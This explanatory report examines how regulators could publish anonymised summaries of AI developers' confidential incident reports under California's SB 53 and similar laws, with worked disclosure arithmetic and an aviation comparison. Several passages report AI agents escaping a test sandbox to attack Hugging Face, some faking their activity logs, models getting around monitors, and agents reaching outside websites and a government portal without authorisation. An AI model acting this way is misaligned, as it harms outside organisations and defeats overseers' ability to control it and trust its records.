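# Releasing confidential information about AI developers to researchers without identifying them

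## What AI developers report in confidence, and how a release can give it away

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, an artificial intelligence model above a legal computing threshold, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. The few companies that qualify now give governments and independent evaluators confidential reports about how they train their models, what goes wrong, and how dangerous they judge their systems to be. Researchers want to use these reports, but the companies want them to stay private. Statistical offices have faced the same conflict for decades with censuses and business surveys. They use statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for altering, grouping or withholding data so that a publication does not reveal what any one person or firm reported. These methods work best on large populations, so they are much harder to apply to half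 a dozen AI companies.

### The reports and who receives them

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in its training run, the long computation that produces the model. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of one provision of the EU's AI Act, gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the EU's compute threshold. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also fill in a form for each model. The form covers the training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. The *Model Documentation Form* marks which items are for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for firms that build products on the model. The AI Office and national authorities get their items only when they ask.

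Under California's law, as published by CounselStack, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts these reports and summaries from public-records requests, but starting in 2027 it requires an anonymized yearly summary of incidents.

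"Internal use" means that a company uses its own models for its own research and coding, sometimes long before the public sees them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what a report on internal use could usefully include: the share of internal computing these models use, how long they run without a human steering them, the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access.

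Some material goes to evaluators instead of regulators. Anthropic gave internal documents to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and answered its questions about a report on sabotage risk. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters to attack. In August 2026, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the US government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework whose details the government did not plan to publish.

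Researchers have concrete uses for this information. Charnock and colleagues argue that a shift of computing power and staff toward internal use is a sign of how fast AI research is being automated, and figures on human oversight bear on how severe an internal accident could be. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the state's approach as a way to build the evidence for later regulation. That evidence does little good if researchers can't see it.

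### Whose secrets, and what counts as giving them away

Disclosure control, often described as protecting "individuals", here mostly protects companies. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a guide for US government agencies, treats privacy as a right of persons and confidentiality as also covering organisations and firms. The general term for a company, facility or person whose report goes into a published figure is "contributor".

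Models and people need protection too. A figure on how a company divides its computing power could alert rivals to a new training run well before the model comes out. California's exemption from public-records requests also covers reports from employees who raise concerns. An incident account may quote a user's conversation. If a release says that four senior staff can use an unreleased model, their colleagues could probably name them.

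The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology distinguishes identity, attribute and inferential disclosure. Identity disclosure happens when a reader works out whose record it is. Suppose a regulator publishes an account, without naming the company, of AI agents that slipped past internal controls in July 2026, reached the open internet and compromised a start-up's systems. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, OpenAI has already said publicly that its agents did this to the start-up Hugging Face. Readers could therefore identify OpenAI and attribute everything else in the record to it, such as the company's private view of the cause.

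Attribute disclosure happens when a reader learns what a known company reported, even if the reader can't tell which record belongs to that company. If a regulator announces that every developer on its list let models change training code without human review last quarter, it makes each developer's answer public without naming any of them.

Inferential disclosure occurs, to a greater or lesser degree, when a release lets a reader guess a company's figure more accurately than before. For example, a reader who knows the industry's total training compute can subtract outside estimates for the smaller companies to get a close guess at the largest company's figure. Many statisticians do not count this as a breach when they publish survey records. The guide *Measuring Risk* explains that agencies release such records so that researchers can draw inferences, and that these inferences concern the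 behaviour of groups, not individuals. This is a good argument for a survey of 50,000 households, but it is much weaker when one company makes up half the group, because a good estimate for the group is then a fair estimate for the company.

### The intruder

Skinner's *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data* describes a hypothetical intruder who uses published output to try to find out something about a respondent. With business data, the intruder is usually a competitor. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), the European reference work, gives the example of two mining companies that are the only ones in their region. If the statistical office publishes the region's total mining turnover, each company can subtract its own to find the other's.

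With four companies, three would have to pool their figures to expose the fourth's. Hundepool and colleagues call that coalition rather theoretical and think a shared financial adviser is a more likely threat. In AI, cloud companies are in a similar position to that adviser. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Some of these suppliers are also rivals. Google rents out computing power and owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Such a supplier does not know how its customers divide the machines between training and other work, but it knows far more about their computing power than an ordinary reader does.

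The ordinary reader has public estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods guide from a research group that tracks computing in AI, shows how outsiders arrive at a figure the developer never published. One route multiplies chips by time. For an OpenAI image model called ImageGPT, the company gave the usage as about 2,500 chip-days. Each chip could do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and the guide assumes that it ran at 30 percent of that peak:

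2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

Another method calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. When a company publishes almost nothing, the estimator can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. The guide's 90 percent confidence ranges extend a factor of 3 either way for estimates it calls confident, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones, such as its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.

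Those ranges are wide, so a regulator's exact figure would be useful. Estimates of total computing capacity, meaning all the chips a company has available, are much more precise. Epoch AI estimated that in December 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Google DeepMind had 1.58 million (range 1.01 to 2.55 million). These ranges overlap, so an outsider cannot be certain which company had more. OpenAI could be, because it knows its own figure and could find Google DeepMind's in a list published without names.

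Release dates and news reports can also reveal who an anonymised text describes. Anthropic published an account of several incidents without naming the systems involved. A State Department official then described one of them, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's public website in August and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which cites Axios. OpenAI lets affected organisations choose whether it names them and otherwise publishes a general account, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. An organisation that chooses not to be named can still be identified if someone else who knows discloses its involvement.

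### Six companies that everybody can name

A small invented register makes the arithmetic visible. Six developers have reported their training compute to a regulator, in arbitrary units:

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 50 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 100 |

Suppose the regulator deletes the names and publishes the six numbers in random order. People in the field know which six companies are on the list and roughly how they rank. A reader with public estimates of 40, 30, 10, 9, 4 and 1.5 for A to F can match the two lists by rank and identify all six companies. With worse estimates for E and F, the reader might swap them, but the error would be small because their numbers are 2 and 3.

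Publishing only the total is safer, but companies can still use it to estimate each other's figures, and the largest company is the most exposed. Developer B subtracts its own 25 and knows that the other five account for 75. Outside estimates for C, D, E and F come to about 25 together. If these are off by up to 30 percent, about the width of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's capacity, their sum lies between 17.5 and 32.5, so A's figure lies between 42.5 and 57.5. B then knows its biggest rival's figure to within 15 percent, because the errors in the outside estimates concern small companies and have less effect on the result. A can subtract its own 50 and apply the same estimates, but this only places B between 17.5 and 32.5, which is no better than a public estimate with a 30 percent error.

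Even a median can reveal one developer's figure to another. The median of the register is 10, halfway between C's 12 and D's 8. If C knows that it ranks third, it can double the median and subtract its own 12 to get D's 8.

Deleting names is also a poor defence in a census of millions, but there a person can often be hidden among others with the same traits. sdcTools' *Microdata*, the handbook's chapter on individual records, treats a person as at risk when an intruder cannot confuse them with several others. It expresses the risk for a record as 1/F, where F is the number of people in the population who share its identifying traits. If 400 women in a city have the same age and occupation, an intruder who picks one at random is right one time in 400. Replacing exact age with a ten-year band raises F into the thousands. But in the register, "developer with more than 40 units" has an F of 1.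 The vaguest label available, "frontier developer", has an F of 6, or 5 for an intruder who is on the list, so blurring cannot get the risk below one in six. Statistical offices have the same problem with ordinary industry, where anyone can recognise the largest car maker, and according to sdcTools they do not typically release individual business records.

### The protections and their price

An agency can reduce the risk of identifying developers in several ways. Aggregation replaces individual figures with sums, counts or averages. Suppression leaves a figure out of a published table, often under a dominance rule, which forbids publishing a total when one or two contributors make up too much of it. The agency can also add random error, called noise, before it publishes. It can use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a release can depend on any one record, to decide how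 much noise to add. To produce synthetic data, the agency fits a statistical model to the confidential records and publishes artificial records generated by the model. For text, such as an incident account, an editor can de-identify it by removing names and other identifying details.

Secure computation uses cryptography to let companies calculate a joint total without showing their figures to one another or to a central office. It protects only the inputs, so once the total of 100 is public, B can subtract as before. Under supervised access, approved researchers work on the real data under legal and technical controls. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology describes secure research centres, remote connections, fellowships that bind researchers as if they were employees, and licences to use the data elsewhere. In most of these arrangements, the agency also checks the results before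 researchers can take them out.

Each of these reduces utility, meaning how closely conclusions from the release match those the confidential data would give. Hundepool and colleagues plot the options on a map with disclosure risk on one axis and utility on the other. Publishing nothing is at the bottom left, and publishing the original data is at the top right. The agency sets the highest risk it will tolerate and looks for the most useful release within that limit. UK Statistics Authority guidance on synthetic data describes the same trade-off, in which artificial records that closely resemble the real ones are better for analysis but more likely to disclose something.

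Hiding developers' identities in the register quickly makes the data less useful. The regulator could say that three developers used more than 10 units and three used less. That reveals little about A, but a researcher studying how concentrated the industry is could not tell whether the leader has 40 percent of the total or 90. Usefulness also depends on the question. The two yearly totals are enough to show whether the industry's compute has doubled since last year, but a researcher who wants to know whether companies with more compute have more incidents needs each company's compute and incident count, and that combination identifies the company.

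### Where a conclusion can go wrong

Part of the error in any finding comes from the noise, missing cells and blurred categories used to protect the data. This error is the easiest to manage because the agency caused it and can describe it. sdcTools recommends telling users how much information they should expect to lose, even though the agency keeps its measurements of disclosure risk confidential. Users need this warning because, according to the UK Statistics Authority, noise in highly realistic synthetic data is likely to make any modelling on them invalid.

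Incidents that nobody reports are a separate and probably larger problem. In September 2026 the United States had no general system that required developers to report dangerous model behaviour on discovery, according to CNA. The following month a White House working group called such reporting a national security duty, but UA.News found no details on how the government would monitor compliance or punish failures to report. Honest developers can also report late. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June; the company identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, and told the Australian government on September 10. A tally of June's incidents drawn up in July would have missed it. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of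 cases in which models got around monitors and safeguards, while OpenAI had recently made six instances of concerning behaviour public. The two numbers measure different things, since the companies provoke much of this behaviour in their own safety tests and sources told Axios that there was no known tangible harm. Still, the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident. Even if a regulator published all its reports without any confidentiality protections, the cases that were never reported to it would still be missing.

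The remaining error comes from generalising. If all six developers on the register report, the regulator's total is exact because it covers the entire population. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about future companies, and six cases are very few for that. A pattern in which bigger developers report more incidents could be due to developer A alone. The companies also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and SpaceX has since reorganised its business to rent out part of its capacity. A relationship between compute and incidents that held in 2025 may not hold for the same companies two years later, let alone for a seventh company.

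## California's anonymized summary of AI safety incidents

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, provides for confidential incident reports to the state and, starting in 2027, anonymized yearly summaries. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but their first summaries come later, so California will probably be the first state to learn how much it can disclose about a handful of companies without identifying any of them.

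### Which incidents count

A summary can only cover what developers have to report, and SB 53 sets a high bar. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
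- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that doesn't require someone to be harmed.

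An earlier draft of the bill, from July 2025, covered more incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it made any theft of model weights reportable, even if no one was hurt, as well as loss of control that only damaged property and deception with no sign of increased catastrophic risk.

Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case, they must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face this fine.

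### The Hugging Face decision

The attack on Hugging Face showed how much this definition leaves out. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models escaped their sandbox through an unknown flaw in an internal service and apparently attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part and that some faked parts of their activity logs.

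At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

KQED attributes the gap to the law's exclusion of the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's wording excludes only deception that an evaluation is designed to elicit, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Agents that falsify their logs arguably use "deceptive techniques" against their developer's monitoring. Even so, a report is due only if the behaviour also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. In their quoted remarks, the officials do not say which condition they thought was missing.

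The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that other recent incidents also became public through companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

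The threshold may soon change. OpenAI asked for an amendment to cover serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. Their recommendations, announced in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting. The Legislature would still have to change the law.

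### What the yearly summary may contain

Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The incident reports Cal OES receives are exempt from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't cover this summary, so researchers should be able to obtain it.

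SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", but it forbids Cal OES from including information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits. These exclusions and anonymity protect against different harms. A description of an unpatched flaw could endanger a developer even if readers could not tell which developer it was. The number of incidents at one company is probably not a trade secret, but it could identify the company.

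The yearly summary has to cover only incidents. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their confidential assessments of internal-use risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these, and the law doesn't require Cal OES to publish even an anonymized version. The July 2025 draft would have made developers post the assessments on their own websites. Researchers who want to know how companies use unreleased models lost more when that requirement was dropped than they gained from the yearly summary.

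Cal OES can also send individual incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even these copies may be redacted.

No summary has appeared, and none is due until 2027. Cal OES's page for filing reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no method for anonymizing them, and in August 2026 the agency's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing under SB 53. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still listed how to triage incident information among the choices California had to make. That choice affects the summary because the summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The agency must review developers' reports but may ignore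 those from the public.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follow California's model with shorter deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | A new state AI office | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
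| First yearly summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe it has. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains the same exemption from public-records requests, phrase "anonymized and aggregated" and exclusions as in California. New York's office must add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It may also create reporting or publication requirements by regulation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), so it has more freedom than Cal OES to design a useful release.

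The Illinois deadlines come from a summary by Illinois Senate Democrats, and the 2029 date comes from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that each developer must publish a redacted copy of its audit report. The public knows which company each report covers, so an intruder could compare the reports with the anonymous summaries.

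The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which the state set up at Binghamton University, will test advanced AI systems and advise officials. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, it can study only what companies disclose publicly. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported that the center will help the state's AI office review the safety frameworks that companies submit, but companies must also publish those frameworks. The law lets the office send confidential incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities", but Section 1422 does not mention the center or specify whether a center at a public university qualifies. For now, the center's researchers can expect to see the same yearly summary as the public.

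### "Four incidents from two developers"

Suppose in one year developer A in the example register reports three incidents, B reports one and the other four report none. The state publishes a single sentence: "We reviewed four incidents from two developers." Different readers can learn different things from it.

| Reader | Already knows | Can work out |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its own three incidents | One other developer reported exactly one incident |
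| B | Its own incident | One other developer reported exactly three |
| C | That it reported none | Two of the other five reported four between them |
| Newspaper reader | One reported incident at A | A reported one to three, and another developer reported at least one |

The sentence gives A and B exact figures for a rival without naming it. Public estimates of compute help them guess which rival it is. Suppose, for illustration, that incidents occur independently and in proportion to training compute. B has 25 of the 50 units of compute outside A, so if A guessed that the other developer was B, it would be right half the time.

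B can do much better. The other five developers have 50, 12, 8, 3 and 2 units, and one of them reported all three remaining incidents. The probability that a given developer had all three is proportional to the cube of its compute. A's share is therefore

50³ ÷ (50³ + 12³ + 8³ + 3³ + 2³) = 125,000 ÷ 127,275 ≈ 98 percent.

B can be almost certain that A reported three incidents. As with the compute totals, the largest company is the most exposed.

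The state could leave out the number of developers and publish only "four incidents". B would then know that the other five developers reported three incidents in total, but not that all three came from one company. On the same assumption, the chance that A had all three would fall to (50 ÷ 75)³, or about 30 percent. A would learn as much as before, because the one remaining incident can only come from one developer. Researchers would lose important information, because they could no longer tell whether the incidents reflect a problem at one company or across the industry.

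A range such as "one to five incidents" hides more than an exact count. If a developer reported three incidents, it learns only that the others reported at most two in total. But a researcher could not tell a year with one incident from a year with five.

Adding detail to the summary discloses much more. A table would likely split the four incidents by quarter and by whether they involved internal use, since every report records both. A could then subtract its own three incidents, and the remaining entry would describe B's. Even a summary that reports no incidents for the year tells everyone that each developer reported none. Companies may not mind this, but it shows that an aggregate is not automatically anonymous.

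A newspaper reader could identify the wrong developer, because the event they read about may not be in the count. Someone who read about the Hugging Face attack and then saw "one incident from one developer" in a summary for 2026 would naturally conclude that the developer was OpenAI. But if OpenAI filed no report because the attack fell below the threshold, the reader would have attributed another company's incident to OpenAI.

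### Subtracting one state's summary from another's

Comparing the states' summaries might identify a company even if each summary is safe on its own, because the three laws cover largely the same companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover effectively any major frontier developer in the world. The summaries should therefore describe mostly the same incidents, and any difference between them will be small and informative.

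Both California and New York may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York requires the developer to send it a copy, but California can accept a federal rule that involves no report to the state. Hoefer (2026) wrote in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force had put an under secretary of war in charge of designing a process for labs to report incidents to federal officials, so a federal channel may exist before long.

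Suppose that it does, that the states accept it, and that B is the only developer to use it. A reports to both states directly. New York counts four incidents and California counts three:

4 − 3 = 1, which is B's incident.

An intruder needs to know that B uses the federal channel, which B might mention in its published safety documents. If both states also break their counts down by quarter and internal use, the intruder can subtract one state's counts from the other's in each cell and learn the quarter of B's incident and whether it involved internal use.

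Different reporting periods have a similar effect. If both states start counting on the same day but California stops on December 31 and New York on January 31, the difference between their summaries isolates the incidents reviewed in January. With so few reports, there might be only one such incident, and a news story from that winter could identify it.

Rounding can prevent this. If both states round to the nearest five, counts of three and four both become five, hiding the difference. Using the same cutoff dates would also help, but only if both states receive the same reports. Neither section 22757.13 of California's code nor section 1422 of New York's requires the two offices to coordinate. However, New York's power to share reports with other governments would let it check a draft against another state's figures.

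### Whistleblowers

California's attorney general must publish a separate summary, also starting in 2027. It covers reports from "covered employees", the people at frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The same exclusions apply, and the attorney general must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

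The most likely intruder is the employer, which knows far more than an outsider. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition of a covered employee is unclear. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the few people on the safety team who handle catastrophic risk. If a summary describes a concern that only an eight-person team could have known about, an employer guessing at random would have a one in eight chance of being right. Most employers could do better, since a manager may remember who objected to a particular test.

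The law also creates records that could help an employer identify who made a report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and share its contents with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a complaint isn't shared with anyone it accuses. If the directors have seen one complaint this year, about a skipped evaluation, and the attorney general's summary mentions a report about a skipped evaluation, they can infer that someone probably took the complaint outside the company. Even if the internal channel hid the person's name, the complaint's subject and timing would narrow the list of possible sources.

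The consequences for the employee can be severe, and the deterrent to retaliation is weak. LawAI notes that the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, but up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The employee can also sue, and then the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But a lawsuit helps only after the employee has been harmed, so the attorney general has good reason to publish less than Cal OES does. In the first years, it might be safe to publish only a single count of reports for all companies, with no subjects or dates. The attorney general could add descriptions once several years of reports have accumulated.

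That count would leave out contractors, because the final law covers only employees. The July 2025 draft also protected contractors, and LawAI says that frontier companies often use them to test their models.

### What small counts support

Suppose the first California summary reports zero incidents. A common way to interpret a count of rare events is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number in a year is λ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a year without any reports would happen only 5 percent of the time:

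e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ≈ 3.

A year with no reports is therefore compatible with an expected rate of up to about three a year. This also applies to individual companies, so a developer that reported nothing might have as high an underlying rate as one that reported three incidents.

Four incidents in a year are compatible with an underlying rate of about 1.1 to 10.2 a year, so trends are very hard to detect. If the count rose from four to eight the next year but the underlying rate had not changed, each of the twelve incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and eight or more would fall in the second year about 19 percent of the time. The second year's count would have to reach twelve before a rise that large would happen by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

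Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. A and B reported all four incidents in the register, but they also have 75 percent of the compute, so this is weak evidence that smaller developers are safer. If every unit of compute were equally likely to produce an incident, the probability that all four came from A and B would be 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. A researcher could check this from the full register, but not from a summary that listed only "four incidents from two developers."

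One flaw in a company's test environment can cause several incidents, so A's three might have come from a single failure. When incidents cluster like this, the true uncertainty is even wider than these ranges.

The reporting threshold matters more than this arithmetic. The bound of three applies only to incidents that developers recognize as reportable and then report. If they report only one serious incident in a hundred, zero reports is compatible with 300 serious incidents a year. In 2026, California could easily have received no reports despite serious incidents. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also failed to cover break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, and an earlier one by OpenAI agents at a German website. A summary listing no incidents for that year would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone who took it as a measure of safety.

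Individual companies' silence is just as hard to interpret. When KQED wrote about Hugging Face in July, it warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others may have had incidents even though they had not made similar disclosures. By September, Meta had publicized some incidents.

Small counts are better evidence that something can happen than of how often it happens. A single confirmed report of a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk would show that this happens outside tests designed to provoke it. Researchers would learn more from a careful description of such a case than from the count, which is one reason for proposals to collect reports of near misses, as aviation does.

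Lowering the threshold would produce larger counts, which would make trends easier to see after a few years. The first count under a new definition would not be comparable with the previous year's, so Cal OES would need to publish the count under both definitions for at least one year. Larger counts would do little to protect confidentiality, though. If A reported 30 incidents, B reported 10 and the others reported none, B could still work out from "40 incidents from two developers" that a single rival had reported exactly 30.

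## Aviation's de-identified incident reports

A yearly count like California's leaves out how each incident happened. In American aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has published accounts of individual incidents for fifty years. Pilots and other aviation workers send it descriptions of mistakes and hazards, and its staff remove identifying details and put some of the accounts in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, pays for the system, and NASA runs it.

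The system grew out of a crash that a shared report might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

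The FAA launched a reporting program in April 1975, and NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licenses, agreed that August to handle the reports. The reasoning, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), was that people would report more freely if a third party received the reports and kept everyone involved anonymous.

### From a pilot's form to a public record

Suppose a captain descends below her assigned altitude, notices, and climbs back. She fills in a form online or on paper. The top part, called the ID strip, has her name and contact details, and the rest is her account of what happened.

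NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. The analysts are pilots, retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, the analysts send an alert without identifying details to whoever can fix it. If the first officer and the controller also reported the descent, the analysts combine the three reports into one record.

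The analysts then choose which reports to process fully. They sort the details into standard categories and may telephone the captain to clear up anything ambiguous. They have to call before NASA date-stamps the ID strip and returns it to her as a receipt, because NASA keeps no copy. After a final check, NASA adds the coded record and the edited narrative to the public database and destroys the original report. It can then no longer reveal her name or ask her further questions.

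By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports, and now usually receives over 10,000 a month. Most of these reports probably never reach the database. InvestigateWest, a news site, reported some years ago that staff fully processed only 20 percent of reports, and the system's director at the time said its funding had been flat since 1997.

The captain also gets legal protection. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for her report or use it to punish her. It could still learn of the descent some other way, for example from radar. In that case she can show her stamped strip, and the FAA will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

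- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she is unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record that she broke a rule, a finding that would make her ineligible for the protection if she broke another within five years. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names included.

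### Why a pilot can hide in the crowd

De-identifying an incident report takes more than removing names. The FAA's rule requires deleting everything that might help establish who filed a report or who appears in it, and an account of a flight is full of such details. NASA's *ASRS Coding Taxonomy* reduces the date to a month and the time to one of four six-hour blocks. It also includes a made-up airport code, ZZZ, that can stand in for a real one. According to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, an article from a pilots' association, "Airport ZZZ" has become an aviation in-joke.

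De-identified reports keep a good deal of detail. One record in Hugging Face's *asrs aviation reports*, a copy of part of the database, describes a Boeing 737-700 on its initial approach to John Wayne Airport in California, at 5,000 feet, on a morning in August 2018. It lists the operator only as "Air Carrier". If ten such planes landed there each morning, the record could describe any of 310 flights that month, flown by up to 620 pilots, and a random guess would pick the right pilot about one time in 620.

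One careless phrase in the narrative can undo this. If the pilot mentions a thunderstorm that closed the airport for an hour, and only one day that month had such a storm, only ten of the 310 flights remain possible matches. An analyst therefore has to read the whole narrative as well as coarsen the date and time. Even then, the pilot's own airline could probably find the flight from its recorders and crew lists, and the FAA's waiver does not bind an employer.

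De-identification works in aviation because many airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, and their crews repeatedly make the same kinds of mistakes. The cause of an incident therefore does not single anyone out, so the analyst can publish it, and the cause is what researchers need most.

### The same steps on an AI incident

AI incidents are much harder to de-identify than aviation incidents. For example, an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications in May and August 2026. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. The table applies ASRS-style editing to each detail.

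| Detail | How it identifies the developer | Safer wording | What a researcher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Directly | "A frontier developer" | Whether one company keeps having the same problem |
| May and August 2026 | Readers can match the months to news reports | "2026" | Whether new safeguards came before or after |
| State Department | Its officials know who sent the forms | "An outside organization" | How sensitive the target was |
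| Online visa form | Only one known case involves visas | "A website" | What the agent was able to do there |
| The model switched to the real form when the practice one failed | Anthropic has described this publicly | "The agent acted outside its test environment" | The cause |

After all five edits, the record reads, "In 2026, an AI agent that a frontier developer was testing acted on an outside organization's website." This hides Anthropic's identity fairly well because OpenAI and other AI companies have disclosed a series of similar breakouts, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But a researcher would learn almost nothing new from it.

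The cause is the useful part of a report because it helps other developers test for the failure and prevent it. If an agent used the real page because the practice page was broken, developers can break the practice page on purpose to see what their own agents do, and they can block the real site. But if the editor keeps the cause, anyone who has read about the visa applications will recognize the case. The editor could wait until three developers had reported the same failure and then describe it without dates or targets. With six developers in the example register, that might take years, and the warning would come too late for whoever had the next incident.

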